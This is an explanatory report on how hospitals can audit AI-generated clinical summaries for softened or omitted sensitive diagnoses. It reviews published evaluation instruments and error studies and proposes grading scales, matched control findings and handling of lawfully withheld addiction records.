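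None of the three reasons describes a finding that is present but weakened. One clinician might file "drinks socially" under hallucination because the letter didn't support it, and another under missing information because the summary omitted the severe disorder. The highlighting is still valuable, because someone could sort the marked passages by diagnosis and direction of change without repeating the review. The clinicians also disagreed a good deal about whether an item was wrong at all. Median agreement between pairs, across layout and content questions together, was a Cohen's kappa of 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa tends to be low when most answers are "yes", as they were here, so this figure somewhat overstates the disagreement.

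*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an error that a rater found by checking the full record. An AI summary of a simulated primary care record stated that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication "due to worsening control". According to the record, the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the lower one, and the repeat blood test had not yet taken place. The invented reason made the diabetes sound worse, but it was so ordinary that someone reading only the summary would have had little reason to question it.

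The same evaluation illustrates how a review can favour softening. AI summaries often did better than clinicians' on qualities including how acceptable their language would be to share with a patient. That is a reasonable quality to want, but "drinks socially" is easier to share than "alcohol use disorder, severe", so a softened summary could gain points unless a separate question covers faithfulness to the record.

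A random sample of finished summaries also misses any patient for whom the tool produced nothing. When Carenzo and colleagues built their system, GPT-4's default content filter blocked prompts containing language it classified as violent, and the team had to install a custom setting. Notes about assault, abuse or self-harm seem most likely to trigger such a filter. The Dutch researchers excluded six cases in which the tool had failed to generate a summary, for reasons the article does not give. It is safer for auditors to sample admissions and check what the tool produced for each.

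### What a rating instrument can register

Many evaluations use their own questions, which makes results hard to compare. The Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument (PDSQI-9) is an attempt at a standard. A group at the University of Wisconsin, with colleagues at Epic and other institutions, adapted it from an older instrument for clinician-written notes. Nine experts worked on it in three rounds. They reviewed the literature and chose what to measure, then defined each item and its scoring, and finally had three senior physicians try it out until they agreed on the wording.

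The experts dropped two of the old items, "up-to-date" and "consistent", because they thought other items covered them. They added one on whether the summary cites its sources and one on stigmatising language, which could affect how models word a diagnosis. Reviewers using the finished instrument score a summary from 1 to 5 on whether it is cited, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct and synthesised, and answer yes or no on whether it uses stigmatising language.

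To validate it, the group needed both good and bad summaries. They took three to five notes for each of 200 patients, then used GPT-4o to summarise half of the cases and two smaller models to summarise the rest. Some prompts contained "anti-rules" that told the model to make mistakes such as hallucinations and omissions, and the smaller models received only prompts of this kind. Seven physicians then did 779 evaluations. The scores clearly separated the summaries GPT-4o wrote without anti-rules from those of the smaller models (p < 0.001).

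This test was easy because it compared summaries that a strong model was meant to write well with summaries that weak models were told to write badly. An instrument could pass it even if its score barely changes when an otherwise good summary leaves out the severity of one diagnosis.

The item for accuracy does have room for softening. Its instructions cover "falsification", which includes changing a critical detail so that it is no longer true to the notes. Applying the published scoring guide to the invented patient, whose record says "alcohol use disorder, severe" with drinking up to the day of admission, gives something like this:

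| Wording in the summary | Likely accuracy score | Matching description in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks socially | 2 | One major error with an overt falsification |
| Some problems with alcohol | 3 | Incorrect specificity in a diagnosis |
| History of alcohol use disorder | 4 | Timing misaligned, diagnosis still factual |
| Alcohol use disorder | Possibly 5 | Every statement traceable to the notes |

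Raters could disagree about any of these rows, and the last is the hardest to score. Nothing in "alcohol use disorder" is false, so a rater might give full marks for accuracy and mark the missing "severe" as an omission under thoroughness. Another might not count it at all. Leaving the word out also doesn't lower the succinctness score, since the top mark goes to a summary with the fewest words possible.

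Even when the score falls, it applies to the whole summary. An accuracy score of 3 could come from a softened alcohol diagnosis or from a kidney problem described too specifically. A hospital with a thousand scored summaries could count its 3s, but would have to reopen each one to learn which diagnoses had changed and how.

Agreement between raters also varied a lot by item:

| Item | Krippendorff's alpha |
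|---|---|
| Cited | 0.77 |
| Succinct | 0.66 |
| Thorough | 0.42 |
| Organised | 0.40 |
| Accurate | 0.39 |
| Useful | 0.35 |
| Synthesised | 0.31 |
| Comprehensible | 0.15 |

The group's headline figure is higher, an intraclass correlation of 0.87 for the whole instrument. This measures the reliability of several raters' average score, and averaging cancels out much of their disagreement. For accuracy, the average of five raters had a reliability of 0.79. The standard Spearman–Brown formula converts this to about 0.43 for a single rater, and the figure for thoroughness is nearly the same. A hospital that assigns one reviewer to each summary should expect the lower value. Agreement is therefore mediocre on accuracy and thoroughness, the two items where softening could show up. This is partly because most summaries scored 4 or 5 for accuracy, which left little variation for raters to agree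 on.

As the notes grew longer, thoroughness scores fell and raters disagreed more about them. Patients with long psychiatric or addiction histories often have long records, so the scores for their summaries may be the least dependable.

The validation also excluded psychiatry notes, although psychiatry appears in a list of the note types in the final data, a discrepancy the article doesn't explain. A family doctor's notes can still include psychiatric diagnoses, but nobody has shown how well raters agree when much of the record concerns suicidality, psychosis or addiction.

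### Error categories and harm grades

Counting errors one at a time should be more informative than scoring a whole summary. The largest such count comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They call the framework CREOLA. They all worked for Tortus AI, which was developing the note-writing product they tested, so they had an interest in a good result. However, they published their prompts and used public data.

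In 18 experiments, most of which varied the prompt or the workflow, GPT-4 wrote notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and every sentence of the transcript against the note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) were clinically relevant and missing from the note.

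These two percentages have different denominators, so their ratio of a little over two to one understates how much more common omissions were than hallucinations. Each note averaged about 3.8 omitted sentences and 0.4 hallucinated ones, a ratio of about nine to one. The doctors also marked an error as major if it could change the diagnosis or treatment. Because 44% of hallucinations were major and only 17% of omissions were, Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. That is true of any one error, but omissions were so much more common that there were 286 major omissions in total, compared with 84 major hallucinations.

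CREOLA divides hallucinations into fabrications, negations (the note contradicts something relevant), false causes and mixed-up contexts. Changing a patient's account of their drinking to "drinks socially" might count as a fabrication or a negation. Dropping the word "severe" from a diagnosis might count as an omission if the doctor judged that the note didn't properly represent the sentence in the transcript, or it might not count as an error at all. None of the categories distinguishes changes that soften a finding from changes that harden it.

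The article categorizes omissions separately, by where the missing information belonged. About 35% of the major omissions, or roughly 100, involved the patient's medical, medication, family or social history. This category includes drinking and smoking, so it may contain some of the omissions most relevant to this report, alongside missing allergies and past operations. One of the early prompts had a separate heading for "sensitive information", but the article reports no error rate for that heading.

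In the last step, a reviewer grades harm by combining how serious the consequence would be with how often the error occurs. The team borrowed this approach from the safety assessment of medical devices. Likelihood is "very high" for an error in over 90% of notes and "very low" for an error in under 1%. This makes sense for a fault that could affect any patient, but it can mislead for selective softening. Suppose one patient in 200 has HIV and the tool drops the diagnosis every time. The error appears in 0.5% of notes, so its likelihood is "very low", although it is certain for patients with HIV. Calculating the likelihood separately for patients with the diagnosis would correct this.

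*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on 100 randomly chosen visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. It found inaccuracies in 10% of summaries, hallucinations in 42% and omissions of relevant information in 47%. These rates are mainly of historical interest because the model dates from 2023. One summary described a former drinker as a former smoker. Many of the errors counted as hallucinations occurred because the model filled in words that the hospital had redacted to protect privacy, or added standard follow-up advice.

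The researchers also published a breakdown of the omissions, 64 in all, with examples. Three of them stand out:

- a concern that the patient had overdosed on Tylenol (paracetamol), filed under omitted symptoms
- a report of a suspicious injury, in a category of its own
- a urine test positive for cocaine, filed under urinalysis results, with the reviewer's remark that it was "not extremely relevant"

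A model that selectively omitted sensitive findings would drop content like possible self-harm, possible abuse and drug use. These three omissions are in separate categories because the researchers sorted omissions by their place in the medical history. Three cases are too few to show a pattern, and the same list includes a heart murmur, a laceration and several X-rays. Interpreting the three cases requires knowing how many overdose concerns, injury reports and drug tests were in the 100 original notes. Dropping three out of four would be alarming, but dropping three out of 40 would be a lower omission rate than the model had for much of the other content.

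These omissions didn't stand out in the harm scores either. An emergency physician scored each of GPT-4's errors from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death), and the average was 0.57. Only three errors scored 4 or more: an invented stroke, an omitted stroke alert and an omitted eye pressure measurement. The missing overdose concern, injury report and cocaine result must therefore have scored 3 or less, which means temporary harm at worst. Those scores may have been right for these patients. They may also reflect the perspective of the emergency department, where the overdose has been dealt with by the time anyone writes the summary. A family doctor deciding how many tablets to prescribe would still need to know about it.

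### How an overall rate hides selective softening

Most of these checks end in one number, such as an omission rate of 3.45%. Suppose 10% of the findings in a hospital's records are sensitive, and the summariser omits 3% of findings of every kind. Then a new version of the model starts to omit 6% of the sensitive findings and still 3% of the others. The overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind is:

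0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 6% = 2.7% + 0.6% = 3.3%

The omission rate for sensitive findings has doubled, but the overall rate has risen only from 3.0% to 3.3%. In an audit of 1,000 findings, that means about 33 omissions instead of about 30. Chance alone would routinely move the count by five or so in either direction, so nobody would notice the increase.

The problem is worse for rarer diagnoses. If HIV accounts for 1% of findings, a model that left out every mention of it would raise the overall omission rate only from 3.0% to just under 4.0%. The same arithmetic applies to softening and to any other error that a hospital reports as a single percentage.

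An overall omission rate can improve while sensitive findings get worse. If the new version omits 6% of sensitive findings but only 2.6% of the others, the total comes to 2.94%, slightly better than before. This is a realistic worry because developers tune their prompts to lower the total. Asgari and colleagues compared two of their prompts on the same 25 consultations and found that the later one reduced major omissions from 24 to 10 and minor ones from 114 to 74. These totals don't show whether omissions of drinking or depression also fell. Reporting sensitive and control findings separately would show this without adding reading time, provided that reviewers had recorded what each finding was.

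### What official guidance can require

External rules could oblige hospitals to report results this way, but the rules mentioned in the published evaluations are mostly standards for the document. Carenzo and colleagues designed their prompts to produce summaries that met Royal College of Physicians guidelines and NHS England's information standard for discharge summaries. A summary can meet a document standard and still misstate the severity of a diagnosis recorded in the notes. Medical device law may not help either. The Dutch researchers state that their tool does not count as a medical device under current European rules, because it supports documentation and does not make decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

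Two other bodies have issued guidance closer to the subject. NHS England's guidance covers ambient scribing, software that drafts notes from recorded consultations. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has worked with the Coalition for Health AI on guidance for the use of AI in healthcare. Before relying on either as an audit standard, a hospital should check whether the current text calls for error rates by type of diagnosis. A general duty to monitor accuracy would not be enough, since a hospital could fulfil it with a single overall rate. A duty to test for bias between groups of patients would not be enough either, because a tool that dropped every alcohol diagnosis from the records of both men and women would pass a comparison by sex.

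## Choosing the findings to track and grading changes to them

A hospital that wants error rates by type of diagnosis has to decide in advance which findings reviewers will look for and how they will grade changes. The auditor should finish the list of findings before anyone opens the summaries, because someone who has just read "drinks socially" will search the notes harder for alcohol than for asthma. That alone could make the model seem to alter alcohol findings more often than asthma findings.

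### Listing findings from the source record

The list starts with categories, so that reviewers look for the same things in every record.

| Category | What to look for | Details that are easy to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Substance use | Use disorders, withdrawal, overdoses, positive drug tests | Severity, date of last use |
| Psychiatric illness | Diagnoses, psychotic symptoms, psychiatric admissions | Severity, who made the diagnosis |
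| Suicidality and self-harm | Attempts, plans, thoughts | Whether it was an attempt or a thought, and when |
| HIV and other sexually transmitted infections | Diagnosis, treatment, test results | The name of the infection |
| Abuse and violence | The patient's account, injuries, referrals for protection | Who did it, whether the danger continues |
| Reproductive health | Abortion, pregnancy loss, infertility | Date, complications |

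Reviewers have to read the notes, because a keyword search misses too much. A search for "alcohol" won't find "a bottle of vodka a day" or a prescription for naltrexone, a drug that reduces craving. For each finding, reviewers copy the exact wording and the note's date and author, then record the finding's severity, certainty, timing and attribution (whose statement it is).

She also has to decide whether the finding belongs in the summary. The scoring guide in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (PDSQI-9) contains a usable test. An omission is "pertinent" if the missing detail would prompt the reader to act, now or later, and "potentially pertinent" if the detail would only be useful to know. For example, leaving out a specialist's recommendation that the family doctor order a bone-density scan is a pertinent omission, but if the specialist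 has already ordered the scan, the omission is only potentially pertinent. By this test, all four findings in the invented patient's record belong in his discharge summary.

Taking the list of findings from a clinician's existing summary could hide the errors the audit is meant to find, although it would be quicker. Suppose the patient's notes record "alcohol use disorder, severe" but his doctor's discharge summary has "drinks socially". Judged against the doctor's summary, a model that writes "drinks socially" would appear correct, and one that writes "severe" would appear to have hardened the finding. If the doctor left out the patient's HIV, a model summary that also left it out would appear complete.

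An older summary may also be among the notes the model received, in which case the source record contains conflicting entries. The PDSQI-9 guide tells raters not to mark a wrong statement as an error if a clinician's note contains it. This avoids counting source errors against the model, but an auditor who followed the same rule would accept a softened phrase from June's summary. When entries conflict, the reviewer should list both and grade against the one closest to the original assessment. The addiction team's consultation or the withdrawal chart outranks a one-line history written six months later, unless the later entry records a new assessment.

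If the software sends the model only some of a patient's notes, the reviewer should also list the findings in the remaining notes and mark them as coming from unsent notes. An HIV diagnosis missing from the summary has a different cause if the model never received it.

### Choosing control findings

Each sensitive finding needs a control finding that a model would be about equally likely to keep if it paid no attention to stigma. The main requirement is similar clinical weight, and the PDSQI-9 test helps here as well, because both findings should be pertinent to the same reader. They should also start at the same severity and certainty. Here are some possible pairs:

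| Sensitive finding | Possible control | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol use disorder, severe, drinking up to admission | Chronic obstructive lung disease, severe, breathless up to admission | Severe, current, changes care at the next admission |
| Suicide attempt by overdose last year | Bleeding stomach ulcer last year | One dangerous event, affects which drugs are safe |
| HIV, on treatment | Atrial fibrillation, on warfarin | Long-term treatment that interacts with other drugs |
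| Patient says her partner hit her | Patient says penicillin made her face swell | Depends on the patient's account, changes what a clinician should do |

None of these matches is perfect. Doctors could reasonably disagree about whether a suicide attempt matters more than an ulcer. Two clinicians should therefore choose the controls independently and settle any differences before they see the summaries.

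The length of a record and a finding's place in it affect what a model keeps. The PDSQI-9 paper links the lower scores for longer records to models' known tendency to do worse on material in the middle of a long input. A psychiatric diagnosis on page 40 of a surgical record therefore needs a control from a similar position in a record of similar length. The number of mentions should also be similar, since a model is less likely to lose a diagnosis that appears in eight notes than one that appears once.

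The best control comes from the same patient's record, because the model then processed both findings in the same run and under the same length limit. Many records won't contain a suitable one. For example, the invented patient's aortic stenosis is only moderate, so it is a poor match for his severe alcohol use disorder. The auditor would have to take a severe non-sensitive finding from another patient's record of similar length.

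Some diagnoses that seem routine are also stigmatised. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) chose sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia for the experiments in *Artificial Intolerance* because clinicians' prejudices about them are well documented. If an auditor uses cirrhosis as the control for alcohol use disorder, a model that softens stigmatised content may soften both, and the comparison will show no difference. These four conditions should go on the sensitive list or be left out of the audit.

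### A scale for grading changes

For each finding, the reviewer compares the wording in the summary with the wording on the list and gives each of the four properties one of six scores:

- unchanged
- reworded with the same meaning
- softened by one grade
- softened by more than one grade
- absent
- hardened

Reviewers need a definition of "one grade", or one will call a change slight and another will call it serious. Hospitals could adapt the proposed grades below.

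| Property | Strongest | Middle | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Severe | Moderate, or not stated | Mild |
| Certainty | Confirmed | Probable | Possible |
| Timing | Current, or recent with a date | In remission, "history of", or past without a date | Resolved |
| Attribution | A clinician's finding or a test result | An account by the patient or a relative | An account that the writer appears to doubt |

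Wording that no longer describes a disorder, such as "drinks socially", ranks below mild. Suicidality needs its own severity order, from attempt (most severe) to plan to thoughts. Sometimes the reader can't tell which condition the summary means, as when "HIV" becomes "a chronic infection". The reviewer then scores severity as softened by more than one grade, because no other score fits better, and adds a comment that the wording is vague.

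Placing "not stated" in the middle of the severity scale prevents a bias. A model that deletes every severity word makes severe conditions sound milder and may make mild ones sound worse, so the scale should capture both changes. The drawback is that deleting "moderate" counts as no change, even though the reader no longer knows how severe the condition is.

The next table applies the scale to six invented pairs of sentences.

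| Source record | Summary | Severity | Certainty | Timing | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoholic, drinking daily | Person with alcohol use disorder, drinking daily | Reworded | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Alcohol use disorder, severe, drinking daily | Drinks socially | Softened by more | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Alcohol use disorder, severe, drinking daily | History of alcohol use disorder | Softened by one | Unchanged | Softened by one | Unchanged |
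| Suicide attempt by overdose last year | Reports past suicidal thoughts | Softened by more | Unchanged | Softened by one | Softened by one |
| Probable major depression, severe | Major depression | Softened by one | Hardened | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Says her partner hit her last week | Claims her partner hit her last week | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Softened by one |

"Drinks socially" gets three scores of "unchanged" because the summary states it plainly, in the present tense and without attributing it to anyone. Averaging the four columns would make the change look small, so it is safer to count a finding as softened if any property was softened and none was hardened.

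In the depression example, the model hardened the finding by removing "probable" and softened it by removing "severe". Adding the two scores would give zero and hide both changes. The auditor should report such findings as mixed and keep the separate columns, which show that the model deletes both kinds of qualifier.

"History of" is hard to grade because doctors use it loosely. A "history of hypertension" usually means that the patient still has hypertension, but a reader may take "history of alcohol use disorder" the same way or assume that the patient has stopped drinking. The scale treats "history of" as softening a finding by one grade. Some reviewers will find that harsh, but it won't create a false difference between sensitive and control findings if they apply the same rule to both.

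The word "claims" could count as doubt about the event or doubt about the patient. Reviewers can avoid counting it twice by scoring doubt about a diagnosis under certainty and doubt about a person's account under attribution.

Statements that rule something out, such as "No suicidality", need a separate list, because softening them has the opposite effect on the reader.

Reviewers will disagree about some of these scores. Raters using PDSQI-9 only had to mark yes or no for whether a text contained stigmatising language, and they were unanimous for 87% of the summaries and 61% of the original notes. Six scores on four properties leave much more room for disagreement. A hospital should first have two people grade the same few dozen findings, discuss where they differ and add each decision to the written instructions.

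### Rewording that keeps the diagnosis

Hospitals have good reasons to want stigmatising language changed. Huang and colleagues gave nine recent models invented case descriptions in neutral and stigmatising versions and asked them to choose a treatment. The models chose less intensive treatment for the stigmatising versions, and a single stigmatising sentence was enough to change their decisions. Earlier research cited in the paper found that clinicians react to this kind of language too. An audit that counted every change to a stigmatising phrase as softening would penalise a model for improving the record.

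A summary can legitimately replace "alcoholic" with "person with alcohol use disorder" because the next doctor would still plan for withdrawal, but "drinks socially" removes the reason to plan for it. The reviewer can therefore ask whether someone who read only the summary would learn the same condition, severity, certainty, timing and attribution as someone who read the notes.

Even experts trying to write neutrally can fail this test. Huang and colleagues published examples of their stigmatising phrases beside neutral equivalents:

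| Stigmatising version | Neutral version | Same facts? |
|---|---|---|
| "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" | "still has 10/10 pain" | Yes |
| "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | No: less frequent, and he no longer runs out |
| "poor effort with range of motion testing" | "range of motion testing is limited by discomfort" | No: a different cause |

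If a model had rewritten the second phrase this way in a summary, a reviewer should score it as softened, because a doctor deciding how much oxycodone to prescribe needs to know that the patient runs out early. The mismatch also slightly complicates the experiment. The researchers intended to change only the framing, but some of the difference in treatment may come from the changed facts.

The PDSQI-9 item on stigmatising language has a similar problem. Its instructions are to mark words such as "alcoholic", "addict" and "drug abuser", and to prefer "person with substance use disorder". Raters judge the original note and the summary separately. If the note says "alcoholic", they answer "yes" for the note and "no" for the summary, whether the model wrote "person with alcohol use disorder" or "drinks socially". A hospital that used this item alone would record the same improvement in both cases,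 even though "drinks socially" omits the disorder. The PDSQI-9 items on accuracy and thoroughness are partly meant to catch such losses, so evaluators should never report the stigma item without them.

The guide also recommends "She is not tolerating oxygen" over "She is refusing to wear oxygen". That is kinder, but a patient who can't bear the mask needs a different conversation from one who has decided against treatment. For patients who don't take their medicine, *Understanding Stigmatizing Language Lexicons* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) suggests describing the behaviour, which is a better solution. "Took his tablets on three days out of seven" doesn't label the patient and is more precise than "noncompliant".

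### Why word lists can't detect softening

Grading by hand is slow, so a hospital may want to count words instead. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* used this method at the University of California, Irvine, where outpatient clinics tried two commercial tools between late 2023 and mid-2025. The tools drafted notes from recorded visits, and clinicians chose which drafted sections to insert, edited them and signed the note. The researchers collected 98,331 pairs of drafted and final sections, excluded 32,034 whose final text was empty, and searched the other 66,297 for 251 terms that earlier studies had classed as stigmatising.

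At least one of the terms appeared in 21.4% of the AI drafts and 24.0% of the final notes.

| Where the terms appeared | Sections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 48,016 | 72.4% |
| Both versions | 11,836 | 17.9% |
| Final version only | 4,074 | 6.1% |
| Draft only | 2,371 | 3.6% |

Clinicians' edits introduced stigmatising terms into more sections than they removed them from, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The researchers conclude that editing can be a net source of such language.

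These figures could also mean that the AI drafts were too gentle and doctors restored the harsher truth. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no recordings or transcripts and could compare the draft only with the doctor's version. Suppose a patient said he drank a bottle of vodka a day and the AI wrote "drinks socially". If the doctor signed the draft unchanged, the section would be among the 48,016 with no stigmatising terms. If she corrected it to "alcoholic, drinks a bottle of vodka a day", it would be among the 4,074 where a clinician introduced stigma. The count therefore makes an undetected error look better than a successful correction.

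The word list is the other obstacle. Of the 19,877 matches in the drafts, 6,935 were the word "control", which is common in harmless phrases such as "blood pressure under good control", just as "failure" would match "heart failure". These two words, along with "believes", "unsure" and "declined", account for 75% of all matches. Among the 30 most frequent terms, those that could refer to alcohol or drugs, including "alcoholic", "drunk", "narcotics" and even "non-alcoholic", make up less than 3% of all matches.

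Clinicians added "uncontrolled" 333 times and removed it 96 times, which hints at softening in the drafts. The word expresses severity in a phrase such as "uncontrolled diabetes", so some of the additions may have restored severity that the draft had lost. Others may reflect a test result that nobody mentioned during the visit. The published counts don't include the surrounding sentences, so the two explanations can't be separated. If lost severity is common, the errors would concern diabetes and blood pressure, which would point to general rather than selective softening.

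A better list would help only partly, because researchers disagree on what belongs in one. Zhou and colleagues compared four published lists and found 321 different terms, only 45 of which were on more than one list. Just three ("unwilling", "noncompliant" and "nonadherent") were on all four. One list included "can" and "prevent" because it came from advice on how to talk about diabetes.

Software that takes context into account does better, but it may not work equally well in every setting. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (Landi, Alleva and colleagues, 2026), clinicians labelled short passages as stigmatising, privileging (favourable to the patient) or neutral. A model trained on passages from a New York hospital's delivery notes achieved an F1 score of 0.96 (1 means no errors) on other notes from the same set, but scored below 0.70 on discharge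 notes from a Boston hospital. The researchers attribute the drop partly to specialties using the same word differently.

Even a perfect detector of stigmatising language would not flag "drinks socially", because the phrase is not stigmatising. Word searches are more useful at the start of an audit, to pick out possible findings in the notes for a clinician to read.

### Summaries written for patients

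Summaries for patients need plainer words. Patients may soon read them earlier, because the US health department says a new privacy rule will give people their records faster, according to *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (Hughes, 2026). The grading scale can stay the same, because plain language can express severity. For example, "You have a severe alcohol use disorder, and stopping suddenly could be dangerous" is plain and faithful. "We talked about cutting down on alcohol" is just as easy to read but omits the diagnosis.

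Some changes in attribution can be acceptable. "You told us that you drink every day" is a natural way to address a patient, so a reviewer could accept it as rewording when the note also contains the patient's own account. If the note records a clinician's diagnosis, the summary written for the patient should include that diagnosis too.

Some findings may be better left out of a patient's copy. For example, a doctor may omit a report of partner violence if the partner could open the summary on a shared computer. That omission is sound, but the same risk doesn't justify leaving the violence out of the summary for the patient's family doctor. The auditor should grade the two documents separately and never treat the patient's version as the source for the clinical one.

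### Lawful withholding

The law sometimes restricts what a summary may contain. In the United States, the main federal rules on addiction treatment records are in 42 CFR Part 2. *CONFIDENTIALITY OF SUBSTANCE USE DISORDER PATIENT RECORDS*, in the government's online text of the regulations (eCFR), defines the programs covered as federally assisted ones that present themselves as providing addiction diagnosis, treatment or referral. In a general hospital, this means an identified addiction unit or staff whose main job is addiction care. eCFR's *Applicability* adds that other treating clinicians may record a substance use disorder without their notes becoming subject to Part 2. The definition of federal assistance is broad and includes taking part in Medicare. Veterans Affairs hospitals come under a separate law.

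Programs used to need a new consent for each disclosure, but a patient can now give one written consent for all future treatment, payment and healthcare operations (Awanyai, 2026, *The February 2026 Compliance Deadline Is Here*). A hospital that receives records under such a consent may pass them on for treatment under the ordinary privacy rules and doesn't have to store them separately. It still needs specific consent or a court order to disclose them for legal proceedings against the patient.

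The same missing diagnosis can therefore be an omission in one summary and lawful withholding in another:

| Where the alcohol diagnosis came from | Position under Part 2 | Score if it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| A ward doctor's own assessment | Not covered | Absent |
| An addiction program, with consent for all future treatment | The hospital may include it for the next treating clinician | Absent, unless a stricter written rule applies |
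| An addiction program, with no consent or exception that covers this recipient | The hospital may not disclose it | Withheld |
| An addiction program that agreed to the patient's request for a restriction | The program may not disclose it for treatment, except in an emergency | Withheld |
| Any of these, in the patient's own copy | Part 2 does not prevent the patient from seeing it | Absent, unless another written rule applies |

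"Withheld" is an extra label for these cases, and the auditor should count them separately from omissions. The fictional patient's diagnosis came from the ward team, so there is no reason under Part 2 to leave it out of his discharge summary.

A hospital that has to withhold a diagnosis under Part 2 should leave it out rather than soften it. The regulations define disclosure as communicating any information that identifies a patient as having, or having had, a substance use disorder. "History of alcohol use disorder" still does that, so it would breach the restriction and also mislead the next doctor about whether the disorder is current. "Drinks socially" may avoid disclosing the disorder, but it gives the reader false information.

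Part 2 permits some disclosures but almost never requires them, so a hospital may lawfully withhold more than it has to. State law may also be stricter, and may have separate rules for HIV and psychiatric records. This makes it easy to explain away any missing addiction diagnosis after the fact. To prevent that, the hospital should write down each withholding rule before the audit, including the records and recipients it covers, its legal or clinical basis and who approved it. It should check rules that predate the single consent especially carefully, since they may now withhold diagnoses that patients have agreed to share. Wrongly disclosing a diagnosis has also become riskier, because civil enforcement of Part 2 began on 16 February 2026, according to HHS's *Office for Civil Rights Announces Civil Enforcement Program* (2026).

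The reason for withholding a finding belongs in an internal log, not in the summary. When Part 2 forbids a disclosure, the hospital's answer to a request must not reveal that the person has been diagnosed with or treated for a substance use disorder, so a line such as "addiction records withheld" could break the rule. The audit's list of findings needs the same protection as the records it is drawn from. If neither the log nor a written rule accounts for a missing diagnosis, the reviewer should score it as absent.

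## Automated checks and what they miss

Scoring every finding by hand takes a lot of clinicians' time, so a hospital will want software to do a first pass. Some automated checks are good at detecting invented statements but almost useless at detecting missing ones. They can also miss a softened finding, because it is neither entirely invented nor entirely missing.

### Three ways to check a summary

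The simplest check is to have an LLM judge assess the summary as a whole. The hospital sends the judge the source record and the summary, and instructs it to check that the record supports everything in the summary and that nothing important is missing. The judge answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10, and the software flags any summary that scores below a chosen threshold. For the invented patient with severe alcohol use disorder, the judge would have to notice, unprompted and among everything else in the record, that "drinks socially" doesn't match the diagnosis.

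In a fact-list check, a model first lists the facts in the source record, such as the alcohol use disorder, the suicide attempt, the HIV and the narrowed heart valve. It doesn't see the summary, so the summary can't influence the list. A judge then checks separately whether each fact is in the summary. A rule turns the results into a flag, for example by flagging any summary that lacks a critical fact.

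The last kind of check predicts which sentences in the notes belong in a summary. Developers take thousands of past admissions, label each sentence in the notes by whether the clinician's summary reflected it, and train a small model to predict the labels. For a new admission, this model ranks the sentences. A judge looks for only the highest-ranked ones in the AI summary, and the clinician sees any it can't find.

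### Building notes with known errors

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested overall verdicts against fact lists. They used visit notes and transcripts from simulated or scripted consultations instead of hospital summaries, so the data included no real patients.

Researchers often treat the clinician-written notes in two public collections of consultations as correct. Fox and colleagues had a model compare 98 of these notes with their transcripts. In every note, it found at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change the patient's understanding or care. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57, a British collection with actors as patients, and 7.1 in ACI-Bench, an American one. Missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies in PriMock57. Another 10% were uncertain statements that the clinician had recorded as certain, as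 when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

The clinicians were not necessarily careless, since the model applied a strict standard and the PriMock57 notes are intentionally brief. But the notes could not serve as an answer key, for the same reason that an auditor shouldn't take the list of findings from a clinician's summary.

The researchers therefore built the key from the transcripts:

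1. A model listed the facts in each transcript, with a supporting quotation for each, and three further model calls checked the list. For 27 consultations whose facts people had already written down, this method recovered 646 of 650.
2. A model corrected the clinician's note until it agreed with the list. This was the clean note, although 17 of the 98 corrected notes still failed the strictest check.
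3. The researchers made a copy of the clean note with one planted alteration, which either removed a fact or added or changed a statement.
4. Two models from different companies' families checked the newly built omissions, and the researchers discarded any that failed.

This produced 500 pairs of clean and flawed notes. The flawed note omitted content in 298 pairs and added or altered content in the other 202. The main evaluation used 495 of the pairs.

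Removing a fact completely was difficult because 32% of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact, only 71 passed the checks. The researchers therefore also built incomplete omissions. The 293 omissions in the main evaluation consist of 150 complete removals, 86 that left a fragment of the fact and 57 that left a full second statement of it.

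The researchers also had models grade how much each detail mattered. Without written guidance, two generations of one model family graded the same 171 details with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.18, barely better than chance. The researchers then wrote a rubric in which an error is "critical" if the next clinician would plausibly act differently because of it or if it removes a safety precaution, "supporting" if it materially weakens the record, and "peripheral" otherwise. With the rubric, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.66 on 683 details.

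The rubric may not account for all of this improvement, because the models and the details also changed. In a setup closer to the original, agreement with the rubric was between 0.50 and 0.56, still much better than 0.18. Two clinicians, one of them unconnected with the study, later graded 32 findings between them. They matched the rubric-based grades on 25 and were within one grade on the rest.

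The rubric is less clear about errors that soften a finding. Its examples of critical errors include turning a tentative impression into a certainty, but not the reverse. Its examples of supporting errors include "compressed phrasing that loses nuance without inverting meaning". A grader could classify dropping "severe" from "alcohol use disorder, severe" as a supporting error. But the next doctor might then fail to plan for withdrawal, which would make the error critical.

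### Overall verdicts miss omissions

Fox and colleagues scored the judges in two ways. The first, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below its clean copy. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5. A hospital never has the clean copy, so this measures what a judge can do under ideal conditions. The second, practical measure is the detection rate on single notes, read together with the false-alarm rate.

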